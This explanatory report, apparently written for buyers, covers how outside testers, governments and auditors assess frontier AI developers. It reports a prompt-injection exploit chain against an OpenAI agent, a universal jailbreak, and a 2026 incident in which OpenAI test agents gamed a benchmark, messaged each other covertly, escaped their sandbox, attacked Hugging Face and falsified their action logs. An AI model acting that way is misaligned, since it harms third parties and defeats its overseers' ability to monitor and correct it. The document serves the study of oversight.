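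SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with what it called an entirely new safeguard system. Results for the old system no longer apply, so this was a good time for an outside test. In *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI reports that the model lets through only 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on HackerBench, its own test. It also claims the top score, 62.4%, on a biosafety benchmark from the company LatchBio. An outside benchmark is better than an internal one because the developer didn't choose the questions, but the developer can still run it itself. SpaceXAI names no outside safety evaluator in the announcement. It has invited selected security partners to use the model's hacking abilities for defence research, not to assess its safety.

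Grok 4.8 was still in beta testing in late November with no release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

### How the developers compared in November 2025

Developers describe outside testing so differently that comparing them takes some work. The Future of Life Institute compared them in November 2025, using published documents and a survey of the companies. The table shows its findings on the five Western developers it covered.

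| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Snapshots before release | Not given | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, among them METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research | No refusal training, no filters | Two to three weeks | OpenAI approves work based on early access |
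| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Filters off, inputs and outputs only | Three to five weeks | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | No refusal training, no filters | More than five weeks | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – | – | – |

xAI's row shows the best access and testing time, but it relies on xAI's own survey answers to the Institute, which nobody can confirm because no tester is named. OpenAI's row looks more modest but is easier to trust, because readers can compare it with METR's published report. If xAI's answer is accurate, its outside tests finished before most of its staff began using the model, while OpenAI's finished afterwards. That timing favours xAI, because staff use can already cause harm if a model is dangerous enough.

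Google DeepMind paid its testers and let them choose their methods. Its own experts then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. A tester may have found a problem that the company's experts rated as minor, and the public would see only that rating. The Institute found no mention of outside testing before release at Meta. Such testing may still have happened, but buyers have no outside results to rely on.

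Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the freest terms. It told the Institute that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released. However, the partner it named was an academy under China's industry ministry, and so was not independent of the state.

All of these models are now old, so the comparison can't show how a company tested the model it sells today. It is still useful as a list of questions to ask.

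### Missing and late cards

Developers sometimes release a model without a card, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025. Fortune (2025) asked the company whether a card existed or was on its way and got no reply. It also pointed out that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to be open about risk assessments.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. In it the company reported that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and called them its area of highest concern. It cited unnamed third-party testing only for hacking, where the model remained below a human professional. Customers had been using the model for weeks by then.

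Other developers have been late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A late card can still be accurate, but early buyers could not consider it before adopting the model, and outsiders could not object before the release. Readers may want to compare the card's date with the release date and check the change log. SpaceXAI, for example, corrected several results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after publishing it, including some for hacking, self-harm and honesty.

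### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades companies on this kind of evidence. The Institute collected material on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded the companies from A to F in each area. The Institute then averaged the grades.

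Anthropic came first overall with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with an F.

The area closest to outside testing is "Risk Assessment". Three of its six indicators cover the developer's internal tests. The other three cover independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. The Institute put OpenAI in the lead for its broader set of tests and its varied use of outside testers. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. The panel saw "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, in particular the lack of any data on automated AI research.

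The Institute also found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", and recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta set up ways of auditing theirs. It advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff adopt a model widely, rather than afterward. The same timing problem appeared with GPT-5.

For the Index, experts graded what companies had published or told the Institute and did no testing of their own, so a developer that tests carefully but discloses little will score badly. That may partly explain xAI's grade, since the company supplied survey answers for the 2025 comparison but not for this one. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, and an average of C+ may hide wide disagreement. The evidence predates Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and both of OpenAI's GPT-6 cards.

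The Institute isn't a neutral observer either, because it campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company took part in the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised in October 2025. Both count towards "Information Sharing", so they affect the overall grade but not the risk assessment grade. The risk assessment grade is therefore a better guide to outside testing than the overall grade, and the evidence behind it is more useful than either grade.

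### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both worked through the same API as customers, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed so they would not block the tests.

The results were mixed for both companies. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons, but judged o3 better behaved than its own Claude Opus 4 in most of its tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused fewer questions but made more things up. The Claude models were good at resisting some attempts to override their instructions,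 but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

A rival company has advantages as a tester. Its staff know how such models fail and are hard to fool with vague answers, and it has tests developed for its own products. It is also free of the developer's control, which an outside consultant may not be.

But a third party should have no stake in the result, and a competitor gains customers if the other company's model looks unsafe. When two companies test each other's models, each may also go easy on the other in the hope of a lenient report in return. Both gain if the public concludes that the industry can police itself. The 2025 reports contain enough criticism in both directions to suggest that neither incentive fully determined their content, but a reader cannot know what the companies left out.

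The exercise also tested models that were already on sale, so no release depended on it. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested in the exercise.

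## What government testing agreements show

Some of the testers in recent system cards are government bodies that have agreements with the developers. A developer that signs one promises the government access to its models, but outsiders usually don't learn which models the government tested, what it found or what the developer did about it.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety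 improvements. NIST announced no minimum testing period, so access before release could last several months or a few days.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI still makes voluntary agreements and runs evaluations, but it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American AI with that of adversaries and acts as the industry's main contact in government. Because it also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, CAISI is partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

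On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI can also keep assessing a model after its release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST added that the partners had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit CAISI's new instructions.

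The May agreement matters most for xAI, which has said little about who tests its models for severe risks. The agreement provides for CAISI to examine Grok before release, but it isn't evidence that CAISI has tested any particular version, so a buyer would have to ask xAI about that. Meta appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement.

Neither announcement contains terms on confidentiality or on who may publish the results. NIST gave a total of 40 for CAISI's evaluations in May but didn't list the models, so readers can't match the evaluations to products on sale.

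### The British agreements

The British government has published its memoranda with three developers, which makes them easier to examine, but their wording is loose. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, from February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Anthropic agree to continue their research with UK AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, is more tentative, as the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

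Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not define priority access or set a deadline tied to a model's release. It runs for 36 months from signature and, like OpenAI's, is voluntary and not legally binding. xAI is not a party to any of the three memoranda.

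These documents probably aren't the whole arrangement. UK AISI had already worked with Google DeepMind for two years when the company signed, including on testing frontier models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Practical terms, such as how long the testers have and which safeguards they can switch off, may be in unpublished agreements. The two announced joint publications from their shared research, but that doesn't commit them to publishing every test result.

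### What the tests found and what developers fixed

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of an early joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases the American testers got round the model's built-in safeguards and obtained answers that it should have refused. Anthropic had released the model the month before, so customers were already using it when the finding became public.

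The clearest case of a developer fixing a flaw involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser and other software for its user. CAISI had early access to the product in July 2025 and attacked it again after the launch. Its engineers found two security flaws that at first looked useless because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that took over the agent. According to OpenAI, the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

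A test that only counted refusals would have missed this attack, which required expertise in both ordinary software security and the weaknesses of language models. UK AISI employs such specialists too. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of experts in attacking machine-learning systems who look for weaknesses alongside the developers. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

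As Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, OpenAI and Anthropic reported on these collaborations themselves. Their accounts are detailed enough to be credible, but the companies chose which cases to describe, and a flaw fixed in a day is more flattering to report than one the company decided to accept. Findings also don't necessarily delay a release. When UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, OpenAI published the result in the system card and released the model.

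### The June 2026 executive order

CAISI's agreements leave release decisions to the developer. In the summer of 2026, the White House set up a second arrangement alongside them, and the government began to influence when models were released.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several departments had 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

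1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements protect the developer's secrets.
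3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, this access period ends when the first trusted partners receive the model, though people often describe it as access 30 days before release. The public may have to wait longer.

The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives NIST's director a consulting role and has the NSA decide on each model.

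Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, and a developer could ignore the whole process without violating the order.

### Two releases the government restricted

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Mythos 5, had launched three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

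*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the directive to concern about technologies essential to American security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed to the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over safeguards on the military use of Claude. It also noted that Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way. Anthropic had held a testing agreement with the government since 2024, but it still had to withdraw a model after launch.

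OpenAI next released GPT-5.6, on 26 June, only to a small group of trusted partners, and said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and says the government had vetted them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

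### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October on the national security law site Lawfare, treats these events as a licensing system in practice. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the steps together gave the president control over the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them, though no single step created a licensing regime. Congress passed no law authorising this. After the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, the government's "request" to another carried an implicit threat.

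Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but objects to the lack of limits on that power. A president could delay one company's model while clearing a rival's, or give early access to a friendly organisation and refuse it to an opponent, and nobody outside would know. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court.

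The argument also has support on the right. When Trump signed the order, a contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted a mandatory approval regime. In that publication, the contributor counted both June cases as confirmation.

The order's disclaimer and the law both support the opposite reading. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and expects that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. But the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, not under the order, so a company could reasonably fear the consequences of declining a formally voluntary process.

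Conner's description fits June and early July well, but it is harder to confirm for the months since, because both cases predate the finished framework and the government has kept its later dealings with developers secret. Even if "licensing" is the right word, the permission is not a safety certificate. When the administration cleared GPT-5.6, buyers learned that the government no longer objected to a broad launch, but not which tests, if any, the model had passed.

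### The unpublished framework

The administration presented its framework to developers on 4 August. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to the arrangement. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right later asked for the framework's release in a letter that Semafor obtained.

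The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in the case in September, but The Information reported in early November that the administration had declined to produce the key documents (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

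The refusal itself contains some information, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds.
- For the framework's legal authority, the government cited only a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged.
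- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

The earliest message in the last group is from the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the government completed the framework. The list doesn't name the developers or models, so the link to GPT-5.6 is likely but not certain. But the messages show that officials were clearing early users before the written rules existed and continued to do so into September. This supports Conner's claim about control over early access, but it is not evidence that officials also approved each public release.

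Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it did, UK AISI could lose the access it depends on. UK AISI evidently had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI included the institute's findings in the system card on the day it released the model in November. Outsiders don't know whether the framework covered that model.

### Government tests as third-party assessment

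Government testing is strongest in expertise and access. CAISI and UK AISI have specialist staff, and developers sometimes give them models without the usual safeguards. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so a developer can't pressure them by withholding a fee. However, the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can still withhold its next model.

The institutes' independence is more open to doubt. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government covers testing access alongside a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini for English schools. DSIT added a clause saying that taking part will neither help nor harm Google's bids for public contracts. Fortune (2025) also raised the concern that joint research could affect UK AISI's objectivity as a tester. Google DeepMind (2025) says it will share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI, which gives the institute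 a reason to stay on good terms with the company. No known evidence suggests that either institute has softened a result, but outsiders see too few of the results to judge.

Neither institute has a public pass mark, and neither issues certificates. The June order changed this only slightly. The American government now has an official threshold, but it is classified, and reaching it means that the developer can submit the model for review, not that the model has failed. De Mooy (2026) questions the secrecy of this process in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Keeping the threshold secret is defensible if publishing it would help attackers or let developers train their models to score just below it, but it leaves buyers with no criterion to compare a model against. The White House accord of September, which promises external auditors, is a separate arrangement and did not make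 the framework public.

When a developer says "CAISI tested our model", a buyer therefore has good reason to ask which version CAISI tested and when, whether the safeguards were off, and what the company changed afterwards. If the company replies that the results are confidential, which may well be true, the buyer knows that a capable tester had access to the model but has no more evidence than before that it is safe.

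## How to judge an outside review of the whole company

Government laboratories and private testers usually examine one model at a time, most often one about to go on sale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The system cards for OpenAI's products contained no information about this prototype.

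### What a test of one model misses

Brundage and colleagues argue that a test can be accurate about the system it covered and still mislead people about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

The most obvious mistake is to test the wrong model. A developer runs many models at once, including early versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship may be well controlled while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. A test can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because the model's behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it. If a developer gives a chatbot access to the web and lets it run code, a test from the month before no longer covers the product.

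A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model might refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it once the user has split it into innocent-looking pieces. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Similarly, a company may protect its public service well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed to thieves. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

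A company-wide review covers governance and computing hardware as well as models. Governance includes who can stop a release and what happens when staff object. A safety framework may require a committee to approve each new model, but no test of the model can show whether the committee met, saw the results or was overruled. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has and how they were used can notice a large training run that the company didn't disclose.

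### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

The main proposal for such reviews is *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops auditing standards and does not plan to do the audits itself. When AVERI launched that month, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. Its backers include philanthropic funds and AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents.

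In a frontier AI audit of this kind, auditors with deep access to non-public information check a company's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and assess its practices against relevant standards. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not give one institution all the power over AI oversight. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions, which could all gain work or influence if audits became common. These interests are a reason to look for outside opinions on how much auditing is worth paying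 for, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

Because audits differ so much in depth, the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one model, its reasoning text, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
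| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions, staff across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
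| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat, compromised hardware supply |

For most readers the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works. At AAL-2 the auditor starts from company documents but draws conclusions from direct evidence, such as by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the version under review is the one customers get. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that the company had followed its release procedure.

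Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by early to mid-2026. They thought the higher levels were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. A shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle, because the field is so small.

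An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. A thorough auditor may conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Under the proposal, an auditor would also list the conditions on which the conclusion depends, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower assurance level. A reader who finds no such conditions in an audit report can't tell whether its conclusion still applies.

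### What the safety frameworks promise

A developer can commit to outside review in its safety framework. Of the three main developers, Anthropic has the most detailed clause, but it binds the company only in narrow circumstances.

Until it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. In return, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. It also set out a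 process for outsiders to review these reports.

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and cites the move towards external review as one of its benefits. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, is more guarded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, and it expects the reports to make Anthropic more transparent. But it notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

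Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, an outside review becomes compulsory only when a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one associated with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.
- The public version is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

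Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets the first condition. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had become harder to rule out that a model had reached the previous policy's threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. In the summer, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below Anthropic's engineers at automated AI research, so the compulsory clause probably didn't apply.

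The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review since April, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report, and that he would have asked for a review next time "at minimum".

If a full review takes place, the terms are good. The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They may not own a stake in the company or have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic doesn't otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

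The weak point is that the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have normally approved the report, and any resulting plans to develop or release models, before the reviewers receive it. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and their 30 days start then. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier and may later require this.

Anthropic commissions a separate outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this review covers procedure, not whether the company judged risk correctly.

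OpenAI leaves itself more discretion. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it commits to bringing in outside testers when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Its internal safety advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. These clauses concern particular models and don't commit OpenAI to a review of the whole company. The August 2025 version of xAI's framework is even looser. Under it, xAI "may" give qualified outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its safety publications. No outside review of xAI's company-wide risk management is publicly known.

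### Reviews of risk reports

Outside reviews have gone further in practice than these clauses require. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, such as tampering with research or with the training of a successor. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work before the release of gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. Anthropic says METR carried out several reviews of its Risk Reports in the year to October 2026.

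Unlike the outside testers whose results appear in system cards, who measure what a model does, these reviewers read the company's argument that the risk is acceptable and judge whether the evidence supports it. They may find a gap that no test would reveal, such as a safeguard that the company assumes will work but has never tried. But if they read only what the company wrote, they may never learn of facts it left out. A review is therefore more credible if the reviewer saw the unredacted report and could ask for more evidence. Specific disagreements are also useful, because they are evidence that the reviewer examined the company's argument.

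### The Hugging Face investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August and that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. That analysis is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR did the work on OpenAI's premises.

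OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave one another messages in the system that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. About 95% of the attackers were instances of the internal prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also selling to the public.

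METR also found that agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

**Scope.** OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour but not about whether OpenAI had been careless. The public account of the safeguards' failure comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI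 says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but an adviser working for OpenAI isn't necessarily a third party.

**Access.** The original plan was for two days on site, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and supplied a broader set selected by a simple search. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' unedited reasoning. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and estimated from this that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This check is one of the investigation's main strengths because METR did not have to take OpenAI's word that the data were nearly complete.

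The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and it could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had supplied about 5% of the attackers. METR caught these agents making mistakes, expected that it had missed others, and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

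OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how the prototype was trained. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Such a statement is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main finding.

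In September, OpenAI produced a plan for reporting future incidents that provides for outside auditors in complex cases. The value of these audits will depend on who decides which cases are complex and who chooses the questions. The Hugging Face investigators had considerable freedom within their seven questions, but some of the most important questions for judging the company were outside their remit.

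### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it. On 12 September 2026, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer permanently give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever other companies did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

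On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

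Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can demand redactions. The first example came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

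METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

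Anthropic's reason is plausible here, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would interest every competitor. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about ambiguous evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. The question also affects Anthropic's obligations, because a model that speeds up AI research enough would count as "highly capable" under the company's policy, which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review.

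### Two reviews on the AAL scale

On the evidence METR has published, the Hugging Face investigation and the November assessment of Anthropic both belong only at AAL-1 on the scale, although both gave outsiders unusual access.

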